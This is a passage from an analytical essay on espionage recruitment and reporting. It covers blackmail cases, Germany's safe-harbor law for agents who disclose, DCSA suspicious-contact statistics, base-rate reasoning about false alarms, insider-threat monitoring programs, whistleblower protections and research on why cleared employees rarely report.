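Joseph Alsop, a prominent American newspaper columnist, faced this kind of blackmail on a visit to Moscow in 1957. The KGB photographed him with a man in a hotel room and used the pictures to demand his cooperation. Alsop refused, told his friend Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador, and left the country. He then wrote an account for the CIA. The account reached the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, who told senior officials about it, and years later somebody mailed the photographs to people Alsop knew in Washington. Even so, Alsop kept writing his column until 1974, and the KGB never got his cooperation.

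Irvin Scarbeck, a married American diplomat at the embassy in Warsaw, kept a similar trap secret. Polish security officers photographed him with Urszula Discher, a young Polish woman he was having an affair with. They threatened to expose him and to imprison her. He gave them embassy documents, and they let her leave for West Germany. In 1961, a jury convicted him of passing classified information, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison, later reduced to ten.

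The contrast between Alsop and Scarbeck favors disclosure but doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing. Alsop had no clearance to lose and a friend in charge of the embassy, so his c was lower than that of a diplomat whose superiors could end his career. Scarbeck also faced a threat against Discher. Telling the ambassador would have weakened the threat to expose him, but Discher would still have been in Poland, within reach of the people who made the threats.

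Some blackmail works only on the recruiter's own territory. Around 1970, East German officials told a visitor from West Berlin that she faced prison because she had entered on a West German passport, which in their view concealed where she lived. An intelligence officer then offered to settle the matter if she agreed to collect information. Once she was home, the threat meant little unless she went back, and her own government had no reason to object to her passport. But having agreed to collect information might have kept her from reporting the approach.

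### Germany's safe harbor

Section 98 of the German criminal code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or a fine, for working to obtain or pass on state secrets for a foreign power, or merely telling the foreign power that one is willing to do so. Someone who agreed under pressure and then reported it would therefore be confessing to an offense. German law addresses this problem with a safe harbor, a rule that spares or reduces punishment for someone who discloses promptly.

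The section therefore allows a court to reduce or waive the penalty if the offender voluntarily stops and tells an authority what they know. If the foreign power or one of its intermediaries pressed the offender into it, the law guarantees no punishment under this section, provided they stop voluntarily and disclose what they know immediately. English translations usually say "forced", but the German verb, *gedrängt*, can also mean urged or pushed, so the guarantee could cover people who were pressured without an outright threat. Section 99 extends the same protection to people who work for a foreign intelligence service, even if no state secrets are involved. West Germany had the clause in nearly the same words by 1972.

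The offender does not have to undo any harm. By contrast, the code's rule on agents who prepare sabotage lets a court waive punishment only if they disclose the sabotage they know about in time for the authorities to prevent it. But the safe harbor for agents does not cover anyone who has passed a state secret to a foreign power and so put the country's security at serious risk. That crime falls under section 94, which carries at least one year in prison and, in especially serious cases, life. In Germany, the analyst could probably still use the safe harbor after handing over a telephone directory, but not after handing over war plans.

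East Germany's clause was broader, covering all crimes against the state, including completed espionage, if the offender surrendered to the security services and told them everything. But it was less reliable, because the court could always refuse leniency, even to people who had acted under pressure.

In West Germany's figures for 1978, more than two-thirds of the citizens known to have been approached by communist intelligence services had come forward voluntarily, though the figures leave out approaches the authorities never learned of. Most of the citizens approached by East German services refused at once. Others, especially people approached while in East Germany, agreed because they were in trouble or believed they were, and then did nothing for the service after returning home. Section 98 suits this second group well, since they had agreed under pressure and had not yet betrayed anything.

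But the two-thirds figure covers only approaches the authorities knew about, and they knew about many of them because the target had reported. Suppose 1,100 people were approached, 100 reported it, and the authorities discovered 5 percent of the 1,000 who stayed silent. The authorities would then know of 150 cases, and two-thirds of those would have been reported by the target, even though only one target in eleven had come forward. If the authorities were better at finding silent targets, the same two-thirds figure would imply that a larger share of all targets had reported.

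The figures also can't show how much the safe harbor contributed, because people who had refused outright didn't need it. A considerably smaller share of targets living in East Germany and other communist countries came forward. The West German authorities took this as a sign that the services there selected and trained their candidates carefully. Fear for relatives may also have mattered, since a West German court's power to waive a sentence did nothing to protect family in East Germany.

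### Harsh penalties and late reports

A high penalty F gives people a reason to report at once, but it may also keep those who have already missed their chance from coming forward. Suppose the analyst sent the directory, kept quiet, and now wants to stop. If she reports late, she faces F, less any share d that the authorities remit. Her loss is then c + (1 − d)F if she reports and still qF if she stays silent.

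With c at 4 and q at 5 percent, the costs are:

| Share of penalty remitted | Late report, F = 100 | Late report, F = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 204 |
| Half | 54 | 104 |
| 90 percent | 14 | 24 |
| All | 4 | 4 |
| *Cost of silence* | *5* | *10* |

At a penalty of 100, she reports only if the authorities waive more than 99 percent of it. If they waive half, a late report leaves her 49 worse off than silence, and doubling the penalty widens that gap to 94. Harsher penalties make late reporting less attractive whenever the authorities waive less than 95 percent, which is one minus the chance of discovery. If they waive the whole penalty, harsher penalties make late reporting more attractive, because only the expected penalty for silence rises.

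The objection that harsh penalties deter late reports is therefore right about systems that offer only partial credit. It is strongest for the United States, where SEAD 4 offers an uncertain amount of credit and prosecutors make their own decisions. It is weaker against Germany's guarantee for people who were pressured into spying and disclosed it immediately. For other German offenders, the court decides whether to grant leniency. If such a person expects a 90 percent chance of a full waiver and a 10 percent chance of no reduction, a late report has an expected loss of 14, which is still more than the expected loss from silence.

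A higher chance of discovery changes this. With half the penalty remitted and F at 100, the analyst would report once she thought q was above 54 percent. News that the FBI had caught her recruiter might be enough to persuade her, and under SEAD 4 she could still get credit if nobody had confronted her yet. But people who expect discovery can also flee. In early 1979, as West German counterintelligence closed in on secretaries suspected of spying for East Germany, the authorities arrested two and four others fled there. Some may have passed state secrets, which would have put them outside section 98's protection.

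Guaranteeing full remission at any time would create another problem, because the analyst could wait until discovery looked likely and then report without penalty. Germany's guarantee avoids this by requiring immediate disclosure, but that excludes people who have been silent for months. Penalties alone cannot fully solve both problems. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of discovery is better off reporting late only if almost all of the penalty is forgiven, so even a modest penalty for delay is enough to keep her quiet. The initial decision whether to report is easier to influence, because a target who has refused and reports at once needs little forgiveness, and the security office only has to make reporting less burdensome than silence.

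## What happens to a report, and the problem of false alarms

Suppose that the day after she refuses to send the telephone directory, the defense analyst tells her security officer about the consulting firm, the trial report on regional trade and the payment she got for it. Her report will help only if someone picks it out from thousands of others about conference invitations, pushy salespeople and old school friends.

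### From the security office to a case

Her security officer probably can't judge whether the firm is a front, but he can take down the details, ask her to keep the messages, and tell her not to reply for now. He then passes the report to the Defense Department's counterintelligence staff. If she worked for a contractor, her company would send a suspicious contact report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). An industrial security representative, who also inspects the company, would receive it first, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

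Counterintelligence analysts then screen the report. They consider whether the approach resembles a known method, whether a foreign service would want what the client asked for, and whether they can check any of the details. They also search earlier reports for the same company, email address, bank account or photograph. If the report looks promising, somebody interviews the analyst who filed it about things she may not have thought worth writing down, such as which questions the client asked twice and which colleagues he seemed to know about.

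A warning to the analyst's colleagues could follow quickly, and it requires less certainty than an investigation. Reports also feed into broader warnings. Matthew Redding, DCSA's assistant director for industrial security, said the agency uses them to identify the technologies, companies and people at risk (Vergun, 2025, *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*). He was describing an annual threat report, which would come too late for her colleagues if the recruiter can hire and pay them within weeks.

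The FBI may open a case. A 1994 law, passed after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, requires federal agencies to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that classified information may have reached a foreign power without authorization. The analyst has disclosed nothing classified, so her agency can choose whether to refer her report to the FBI. The FBI can begin with an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry, without evidence of a crime. It needs an allegation or other information to open a preliminary investigation, and specific facts to open a full one. Redding said the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, or about 730 a year, but that figure does not show how many began with a report from the person approached.

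### Playing along

The FBI can also ask someone who reports an approach to continue the relationship under its direction, as a double agent. In 1983, Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist working at the United Nations in New York, began cultivating Leakh Bhoge, a student from Guyana. Bhoge told the FBI and spent about three years pretending to be Zakharov's recruit. At first Zakharov wanted unclassified technical material. Bhoge later took a job with a company that did defense work. In August 1986 he met Zakharov on a subway platform in Queens and sold him classified documents for $1,000, and FBI agents arrested Zakharov on the spot.

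As an employee of the UN secretariat, Zakharov had no diplomatic immunity, so prosecutors could charge him. A week after his arrest, the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, the Moscow correspondent of *U.S. News & World Report*, and accused him of spying. Daniloff left the Soviet Union at the end of September. Zakharov pleaded no contest the next day and flew home. The Reagan administration denied that it had traded one for the other.

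Bhoge had no clearance and no duty to report, so his case provides little evidence about whether such duties work. It better shows what an early report makes possible. He gave the FBI three years of information about a recruiter's requests and methods, and evidence strong enough for an arrest.

Few reports will suit this treatment. The double agent has to lie convincingly for months or years, and officials must find documents that will keep the recruiter interested but are safe to give away. Zakharov also came to meetings in person, while the analyst's client may be using an invented name from a country where the FBI cannot arrest him. Playing along would mostly waste the client's time and reveal what he wants to know.

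### How many reports come in

DCSA supervises about 13,000 contractor facilities. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, it received more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports from them and identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). That is fewer than two reports per facility, and about 13 incidents per 100 reports.

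Officials had given higher figures a year earlier. David Cattler, then DCSA's director, said in August 2025 that the agency had received more than 32,000 reports the previous year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Nine days later, Redding spoke of 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. "Serious", "credible" and "incident" may each mean something different. If Cattler's total and the one for fiscal 2025 count the same thing, reports fell by almost a third, but the totals don't show whether foreign services made fewer attempts or contractors reported fewer of them.

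Older totals are even harder to compare. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* gives 6,026 suspicious contact reports for fiscal 2018, but it counts only those that indicated at least an even chance that someone had tried to obtain protected information or compromise an employee. HS Today's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* gives nearly 24,000 for fiscal 2021, apparently before such screening. Much of the apparent fourfold rise could therefore come from the difference in counting methods.

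Companies also decide what is worth reporting. Cattler said one large contractor deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month. If it reported each one, it would send DCSA about 780,000 reports a year, 35 times the fiscal 2025 total for the whole industry. Any duty to report inducements from AI systems would also need a way to handle the volume of reports.

The largest category in fiscal 2025 was the exploitation of experts, with 28 percent of incidents, up from 21 percent in DCSA's previous annual report. It includes conference invitations and requests for consultations and peer reviews, and it replaced résumé submissions as the leading method, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*. Email was the most common means of contact at 30 percent, followed by academic résumés at 15 percent and web forms at 14 percent.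 Entities from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48 percent of reporting, and entities from the Near East for 19 percent.

Some of these incidents are probably innocent. In fiscal 2021, résumés made up a third of all reported attempts. Near East entities accounted for 35 percent of the résumé incidents, which involved students who wanted to do postgraduate research at American centers working on sensitive subjects. A foreign intelligence service could use such a student, but a student with no link to one would send much the same résumé.

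### Sixty real approaches among 20,000 harmless contacts

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real, is unknown for suspicious contact reports, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose an agency receives 60 reports of real approaches and 20,000 reports of harmless contacts, a base rate of about 0.3 percent. Its analysts flag 90 percent of the real approaches and wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless contacts. They therefore flag 54 real approaches, miss 6, and flag 1,000 harmless contacts. Only about 5 percent of the 1,054 flagged reports concern real approaches.

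The same result follows from the odds. Before screening, the odds that a report is real are 60 to 20,000, or 1 to 333. Analysts are 18 times as likely to flag a real approach as a harmless contact (90 percent divided by 5 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18:

(1/333) × 18 ≈ 1/18.5

The screen has done a lot of work, but it started from such long odds that a flagged report is still almost certainly harmless.

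Whether that matters depends on what the agency does next. If it spends two hours checking each flagged report, the checks take about 2,100 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and turn up 54 real approaches. That seems a reasonable amount of work for the result. If it instead suspends somebody's clearance over each flagged report, it suspends about 1,000 people over harmless contacts. A flag is therefore enough evidence to justify a brief check, but much too weak to justify suspending a clearance.

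DCSA's 2,900 incidents are reports that analysts picked out, so they correspond to the flagged reports in this example, not the 54 real ones. The published totals do not show how many later proved to be real.

### What matching adds

The agency could reduce false alarms by making its screen stricter. If the stricter screen flagged only 1 percent of harmless contacts, but also only 60 percent of real approaches, it would catch 36 real approaches and raise 200 false alarms.

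Matching reports against each other can do much better. Suppose the analysts keep the original screen, then check whether each flagged report shares a bank account, company or photograph with a report from an unconnected person. Recruiters who approach many people tend to reuse these, so assume that two-thirds of the flagged real reports have a match, compared with 1 percent of the flagged harmless ones.

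| Method | Real approaches kept | Harmless contacts kept | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 54 | 1,000 | 5 percent |
| Stricter screen | 36 | 200 | 15 percent |
| Original screen, then matching | 36 | 10 | 78 percent |

Matching finds as many real approaches as the stricter screen does, with a twentieth of the false alarms. It still leaves 18 flagged real reports without a match, so the agency should not treat an unmatched report as harmless. The first report of a new cover company has nothing to match. If the analyst files that first report, it may sit in a database for a year before a second one matches it, which is a good reason to keep it.

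The result depends heavily on how often harmless reports match. Harmless reports can match because a genuine headhunter may write to 500 engineers, or a student may send the same résumé to every laboratory in the field. If 20 percent of the flagged harmless reports match, the agency is left with 36 real approaches and 200 false alarms, which is no better than the stricter screen. Analysts should therefore give more weight to two payments from the same stranger's account than to two emails from the same recruiting firm.

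A match also requires at least two targets to report. If a recruiter approaches ten people and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that two or more do so is about 26 percent. At a 20 percent chance each, it is about 62 percent. Doubling the reporting rate more than doubles the chance of a match when few people report.

### Whether the agency can keep up

In January 2026, DCSA announced a campaign urging contractors to encourage their employees to file more reports. Three months later, GAO published its audit, which found that DCSA was short of staff and good tools.

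In fiscal 2025, DCSA had 329 industrial security staff in the field for more than 12,500 facilities, or about 38 facilities each. It carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections, according to GAO. Inspections can reveal companies that fail to report. In September 2025, 1,032 weaknesses in contractors' security programs remained open, and 137 of them concerned reporting requirements, which include reporting suspicious contacts.

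In 2023, DCSA told the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industry as required. DCSA's preferred option would have added 436 posts over several years. By September 2025, the office had adopted none of the options DCSA proposed. Its officials told GAO that the request showed little connection to policy requirements and that they lacked the data to act on it.

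The records system would make matching difficult. Staff described labor-intensive searches through multiple records, and the system cannot identify trends over time, so they have to export the data to work around this. DCSA is building a replacement at a cost of about $163 million, but it does not expect to deploy the last part until fiscal 2028. GAO found that DCSA had not asked the system's users what they needed before writing the requirements.

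GAO examined the agency's resources, risk management and this records system. It did not try to measure how accurately counterintelligence analysts sort suspicious contact reports, so the audit is only indirect evidence about triage. But an agency that struggles to search its own records of contractors is poorly placed to connect two reports filed a year apart at opposite ends of the country.

The Defense Department agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. In August 2026, it told GAO that by December 2026 it intended to define the analytic tools its regional staff need, and that by the end of September 2027 it intended to finish a plan to address the staff shortage. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open.

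### What false alarms cost innocent people

A false alarm about a harmless contact may still hold up somebody's career. If the analyst's client turns out to be a real consultancy, officials may still examine her debts and her undeclared job. A review can delay a posting or a promotion even if it ends in her favor. Executive Order 12968 entitles people who lose their clearance to a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board which hears federal employees' appeals cannot review the merits of a clearance decision, so someone whose agency has judged them wrongly may be unable to challenge the decision outside the executive branch.

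The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose analysts wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless contacts, whoever reports them. An employee who reports one harmless contact has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A naturalized citizen who reports ten harmless relatives and friends abroad has about a 40 percent chance of at least one, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). This gap can arise without any prejudice among analysts, because people with family abroad have more contacts to report, and their risk of a false alarm rises the more conscientiously they report them.

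Officials reply, fairly, that foreign services exploit family ties by appealing to loyalty or threatening relatives. Such ties may well raise the base rate. But even if they tripled it, to about 0.9 percent, the same screen would produce flagged reports from this group of which only about 14 percent were real and the rest harmless. Even a real approach does not mean that its target did anything wrong.

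For years, the State Department barred some diplomats from working in or on particular countries because of concerns about foreign influence. Asian American diplomats complained that these restrictions singled them out and held back their careers. Andy Kim, a former State Department official who later entered Congress, said the department had barred him from working on Korean affairs even though he had never asked to work on them. The department had defended the restrictions as a security measure, but in March 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that it would stop imposing them as a condition of a security clearance.

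Coworker reports can do greater damage, because a false alarm harms someone who did not choose to report anything. Sherry Chen, a naturalized American born in China, forecast floods for the National Weather Service in Ohio. A Chinese official she knew from her student days asked her how the United States pays for reservoir repairs, and in 2012 she put questions to a colleague at the Army Corps of Engineers. The colleague reported her to security. In October 2014, federal agents arrested Chen at work, and prosecutors accused her of illegally taking data from a government database on dams and of lying to investigators.

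Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, shortly before the trial, citing only their discretion. The Commerce Department, which runs the Weather Service, still fired her. In 2018, a judge at the appeals board for federal employees ordered the department to reinstate her, and in 2022 the government settled her claims for about $1.8 million. The colleague had some reason for concern, since a foreign official had asked about infrastructure, but the harm came from how investigators and prosecutors handled the report over the next three years.

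Chen was arrested before the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a program against Chinese espionage and trade secret theft, in 2018. Civil rights groups and academics accused the program of treating scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. The department ended it in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said he had found no prosecution that resulted from bias, but he accepted that the program had created a damaging perception of bias. His finding about prosecutors' motives leaves open whether innocent people with ties to China were more likely to be investigated, which can happen without any biased motive.

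Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, became a suspect without anyone reporting him. In the late 1990s, the FBI was looking for a Russian spy inside American intelligence, and Kelley's career seemed to fit. Agents searched his home and found a map of a nearby park on which he had marked his jogging routes. They took it for a guide to places where a spy could leave packages. The real spy, Robert Hanssen, worked for the FBI and happened to use the same park, so the match, in the sense of the earlier example, was a coincidence.

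The FBI then tested Kelley with a fake approach. A man with a foreign accent came to his door, warned him that the authorities were on to him, and offered him a way to escape. Kelley reported the visit the next day, as the rules require. Investigators took his report as a sign that he was too clever to fall for the trick. If they would also have counted silence against him, the test could not have cleared him.

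In August 1999, the FBI confronted Kelley and questioned members of his family, and the CIA put him on leave for about 18 months. He was cleared only after the United States bought material from a Russian source that led the FBI to Hanssen, whom it arrested in February 2001. The FBI apologized to Kelley, and he returned to the CIA. In 2003, the Justice Department's inspector general criticized the FBI for keeping him as its suspect despite weak evidence.

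## How insider-threat programs combine reports with monitoring

In 2010, the website WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of classified American military and diplomatic records. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied them from a classified network and sent them to the site. No foreign service had recruited her, so she had no approach to report. To catch someone like her, the government needed to notice how people used their access without relying on them to report it.

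President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011 in response to the disclosures, according to an official memorandum, *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*. The order requires every agency that uses classified computer networks to run an insider-threat program, which combines reports, personnel records and computer monitoring to find insiders who may do harm. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write minimum standards, which the White House issued in November 2012.

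Contractors came under a similar duty in May 2016. DCSA's *Insider Threat*, a web page for contractors, traces the change to the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 2013, in which Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people. Weeks earlier, he had told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. His employer knew of concerns about his mental health but did not report them to the government. As of July 2026, eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* still required contractors to maintain an insider-threat program.

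Spies who volunteer are another reason to look beyond contact reports. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 67 Americans who began espionage-related offenses from 1990 onward. Sixty percent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about 24 percent, and family or friends recruited the other 16 percent.

### Officials, records and training

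Each agency must name a senior official to run the program, report on it to the agency head every year, and consult lawyers and privacy officials. Contractors must appoint one too. In a small company, this person may also handle the rest of its security and receive its contact reports.

The official relies on a central team, usually called a hub, which draws on records that separate offices hold. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) list contact reports among the files agencies must make available, along with travel records, polygraph results and logs of who entered which building. The hub also gets computer logs, payroll records, disciplinary files and requests to do outside work. According to the task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), an agency can meet the standard without special software by having people from different offices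 bring paper files to a meeting.

A contact report is more useful when someone can compare it with these records. If the defense analyst reports her consulting client, for example, the hub might find that a colleague once asked permission to do outside work for the same firm. It can then warn him, even if he never thought of the job as an approach.

Agencies must train cleared employees within 30 days after they start work or gain access to classified information, and every year after that. The training has to cover how foreign services recruit insiders and what employees must report. Agencies must also run an internal website where employees can send reports securely.

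### Monitoring and continuous vetting

On classified networks, a program must be able to record keystrokes, capture screenshots, copy the full content of emails and chats, and track files as users handle them. Its analysts set triggers, rules that raise an alert when, for example, somebody prints far more than usual. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), a one-page chart, includes monitoring at least one classified network as a step toward monitoring all of them. The standards do not require the same monitoring on unclassified networks, though some agencies do it.

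Cleared employees must sign an agreement to be monitored, and a banner on the network reminds them of it. They aren't told what the triggers are. The task force recommends hiding the details even from most of the agency's computer staff, whose access makes them a greater risk.

Continuous vetting extends the search to records outside the agency. Between formal investigations, automated checks look for events such as arrests, bankruptcies and overdue debts. Hubs can also use reports that banks file with the Treasury, and can check border records for trips that employees did not report.

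These checks fill a gap between periodic investigations. For decades, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and relied in between mainly on what they reported about themselves. Lang (2022), who directed the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center, writes in *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* that some convicted spies saw the interval as a five-year opportunity, and that some planned to leave before the next investigation. He also says that of more than 200 convicted spies, all but Ana Montes seem to have entered government work without meaning to do harm, so screening at hiring could not have revealed the others' plans to spy.

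### An unreported trip, a debt and 300 downloads

Suppose a logistics planner in the analyst's department flies to Istanbul for four days without reporting the trip. A credit check shows he owes $40,000 in overdue debt. He then sets off an alert by downloading 300 documents about a radar he doesn't work on. He may have forgotten to file the travel form, lost his savings in a divorce, and downloaded the documents to help a colleague.

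To see how much the three signals mean together, suppose the agency has 10,000 employees, one of whom is a spy. The rates below are invented, and the last row assumes that the signals occur independently.

| Signal in one year | Honest employees who show it | Chance that the spy shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported trip | 500 | 50 percent |
| Serious debt | 1,000 | 40 percent |
| Unusual downloads | 200 | 60 percent |
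| All three | 1 | 12 percent |

If the hub knew only about the downloads, the chance that the planner was the spy would be about 0.3 percent. With all three signals, it is about 11 percent (0.12 ÷ 1.12). He is still probably innocent because spies are so rare, but the hub now has good reason to look into his case.

The real chance may be lower, because one event can produce several signals. A parent's illness abroad could explain both the trip and the debt. If shared causes raised the number of honest employees with all three signals from one to five, the chance that the planner is the spy would fall to about 2 percent. A hub that waited for all three signals would also miss the spy 88 percent of the time.

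The hub's other records could resolve the case faster than a fourth alert. If the planner's personnel file shows that his supervisor moved him to the radar project in March, the downloads are part of his job. If he is the colleague who once asked to work for the analyst's consulting firm, and she has reported that firm, the trip to Istanbul looks much more worrying.

Personnel records can also cast suspicion on too many people at once. The task force's guide recommends looking at planned layoffs because they can help identify disappointed employees. During the federal layoffs of 2025, that signal would have applied to too many people to be of much use in assessing any one of them.

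### What monitoring misses

Each source covers something that the others tend to miss.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contact report | What a recruiter said and wanted, from the first conversation | Approaches that the target hides or fails to recognize |
| Coworker report | Changes in mood, habits or spending | Private conversations and the reasons for a change |
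| Monitoring of classified networks | Searches, downloads and printing | Personal phones, home computers and memorized facts |
| Financial and criminal records | Overdue debts, bankruptcies and arrests | Small payments and money that someone else holds |
| Border records | Trips abroad | Whom the traveler met |
| Personnel file | Grievances, transfers and requests for outside work | Anything the employee never told the employer |

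The client's approach to the analyst would have left almost no trace in any of these except a contact report. She dealt with him from home, on her own devices. An $800 payment for her trial report would look like any other freelance income, and using it to pay off a debt would improve her credit record. Monitoring could raise an alert once she opened unusual files for him, but by then he would already have recruited her.

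Extending monitoring to unclassified office computers would reveal more, such as a visit to a job-listing website during lunch. It would still miss everything on the employee's own devices unless the government monitored employees' private lives as closely as their work. Her report could cover the whole recruitment approach without that surveillance.

Monitoring also misses many thefts. Lang cites a study by Jaros and colleagues (2019) in which 73 percent of insiders who removed sensitive material used no technology to get it out. Most often they hid it in a bag or in their clothes. Eleven memorized information and passed it on later. The research covers several decades, so the figure partly reflects a time when offices kept more secrets on paper. A spy who photographs a screen today still leaves a record by opening the file, but this is hard to distinguish from ordinary work if the spy is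 allowed to read it.

### Help or referral

When an alert seems serious, the hub checks it against other records and may open a preliminary inquiry. Signs of espionage go to the FBI, but the hub can send lesser matters to the security office, human resources or an employee assistance program, which offers counseling.

Suppose the planner explains that his father was ill in Istanbul, that he borrowed money for the treatment, and that he read about the radar because he wanted to join the project. The hub confirms all of this. He has still broken the rule on reporting travel, and he still owes $40,000. Suspending him would make the debt harder to repay and give him a grievance, and a recruiter could use both. Helping him with the debt would leave a recruiter less to use.

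In his conference presentation *Insider Threat*, Lang (2018) says many of the people programs identify need support from human resources for problems such as alcohol, stress or mental illness. He wants human resources to be represented in the hub. His 2022 article adds that the hub should quickly clear anyone found to pose no threat, so that the flag does not count against them later.

Support works only if employees are willing to seek it. According to the task force's guide, when an employee assistance program refuses to give the hub information, some insider-threat programs have a more senior official make the final decision. Such access might occasionally prevent a disaster. But an employee who thinks a counselor's notes could reach the hub has good reason to avoid the counselor, and the hub then loses both the information and the chance to help.

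### Whether the programs work

The National Insider Threat Task Force has compared programs at more than 97 departments and agencies with 26 minimum standards, checking whether they have the required policies, staff, training, records access and monitoring. DCSA has checked contractors' programs during its security inspections since December 2016, though it misses most of the inspections it is supposed to carry out. It has also been developing a way to rate how mature each contractor's program is.

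None of these checks measures how much espionage the programs prevent, so an agency could meet all 26 standards and still have a spy on its staff.

Measuring prevention directly would be very hard because so few people become spies. Lang estimates that about one in 100,000 clearance holders since the Second World War has been a convicted spy, and argues that nobody can build a reliable model to predict something so rare. Herbig's 67 offenders began offending over a span of 26 years, at a rate of fewer than three a year. If the programs halved that rate, it could take many years to distinguish the effect from chance. Better detection would also raise the number of known spies at first, so a successful program might look like a failure.

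Agencies could more easily measure how employees respond to recruiters. Lang recommends realistic exercises, including test emails and calls, over online courses that people can click through. An agency could send staff a fake consulting offer and count how many report it. It should not rely on asking them what they would do. In a university experiment by Goodwin and colleagues (2020), which Lang cites, only 20 percent of those who had said they would report sexual harassment did so when it occurred in a simulated workplace, even though reporting took one click.

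The agency would have to keep such a test separate from any investigation of individuals. Brian Kelley promptly reported a fake approach, and his report only made the FBI more suspicious of him. Given his case, employees could reasonably fear that any response to a test might count against them.

### Whistleblowers and trust

A whistleblower who gathers evidence of fraud can look much like a spy. Both may read files outside their normal duties, print documents late at night and resent their superiors. If the planner had downloaded the radar documents to show an inspector general that a contractor was overcharging, he would have set off the same alert. People who know this may decide not to collect evidence, or not to come forward.

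Executive Order 13587 (Federal Register, 2011) addresses part of this objection by forbidding programs to "seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Under the task force's guide, agencies are to teach supervisors and employees the difference between lawful whistleblowing and leaking, which depends largely on whether the recipient may legally receive the information.

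This rule restricts a program's aims, but not what its software records. A system that captures every keystroke on a classified network will also capture a complaint to an inspector general typed there. The guide's list of useful personnel records includes equal opportunity complaints. Hub staff could read them to understand a grievance, but an employee who has complained of discrimination may well see that as retaliation.

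In April 2014, Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that the head of the FBI's insider-threat program had assured his staff that whistleblowers only had to register, and the program would then avoid them. Grassley said he had never heard of such a requirement, and that confidentiality is sometimes a whistleblower's best protection. The program would have needed whistleblowers' identities to avoid them, so registering would have meant giving up that confidentiality.

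Monitoring can also damage the trust that reporting depends on. Lang cites a 2018 finding that 70 percent of employees would quit if they discovered covert monitoring. Far fewer would probably quit in practice, and government employees know the monitoring exists. But a resentful employee can stay in the job and stop reporting.

Lang recommends open and supportive programs, in which managers explain why the program exists, listen to employees' concerns, and publish how the hub handles an alert. An agency can do this without revealing its triggers. He also argues that people's fears can be much greater than the risk, noting that only 5 in 100,000 people have a clearance denied or revoked solely because of a psychological issue. A similar figure for people who report a recruitment approach would help the analyst far more than a general promise of fair treatment.

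This is a good answer to the complaint about trust, and it serves the programs' interests, since Lang considers reports from supervisors and coworkers their most underused source. It is a weaker answer for whistleblowers. Lang counts as malicious insiders people who break security rules to expose what they believe is wrongdoing. Even a hub with kind, well-trained staff could accidentally identify lawful whistleblowers and tell the managers they reported.

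Protecting whistleblowers requires limits on the hub's access as well as goodwill. The guide describes programs in which supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review the monitoring analysts' work. An agency could go further and bar the hub from reading messages to inspectors general unless someone independent of the program approves. A spy might abuse that channel, but the hub could still examine the planner's downloads, travel and debts.

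## Why people stay silent and what makes them report

Lang thinks insider-threat programs make too little use of supervisors and coworkers, a view with a long history at the center he directed, the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Researchers there have tried since the 1990s to learn why people with clearances report so little. They mostly studied reports about other people, so their findings apply to contact reports only where the reasons for silence are the same.

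### What staff said about reporting

For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 federal agencies. They also held six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 non-supervisory employees at two military installations and an intelligence agency.

The officials largely agreed that self-reports are the most common, though only a tiny share of employees make them. Supervisors report less often, and coworkers hardly ever. No agency kept figures, so this ranking rests on the officials' impressions. They also said that self-reports often arrive just before a periodic reinvestigation. The formula c < qF predicts this, because the chance of discovery, q, rises sharply when an investigator is about to start asking questions. Some of what people disclose then may be years old.

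In the focus groups, people distinguished sharply between security breaches and personal problems. One supervisor said that everyone in the room would report a real threat. But supervisors preferred to deal with drinking, failing marriages and depression themselves, and one guessed that for every such case reported, a hundred go unreported. An employee described a colleague who reeked of alcohol in the elevator and whose drinking everyone knew about.

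Many participants did not know what the rules required. Under the regulation of the time, coworkers were supposed to report "information with potentially serious security significance." One supervisor suggested sorting behavior into red, yellow and green, like traffic lights. Some employees saw their supervisor once a year, and others did not know there was a security manager.

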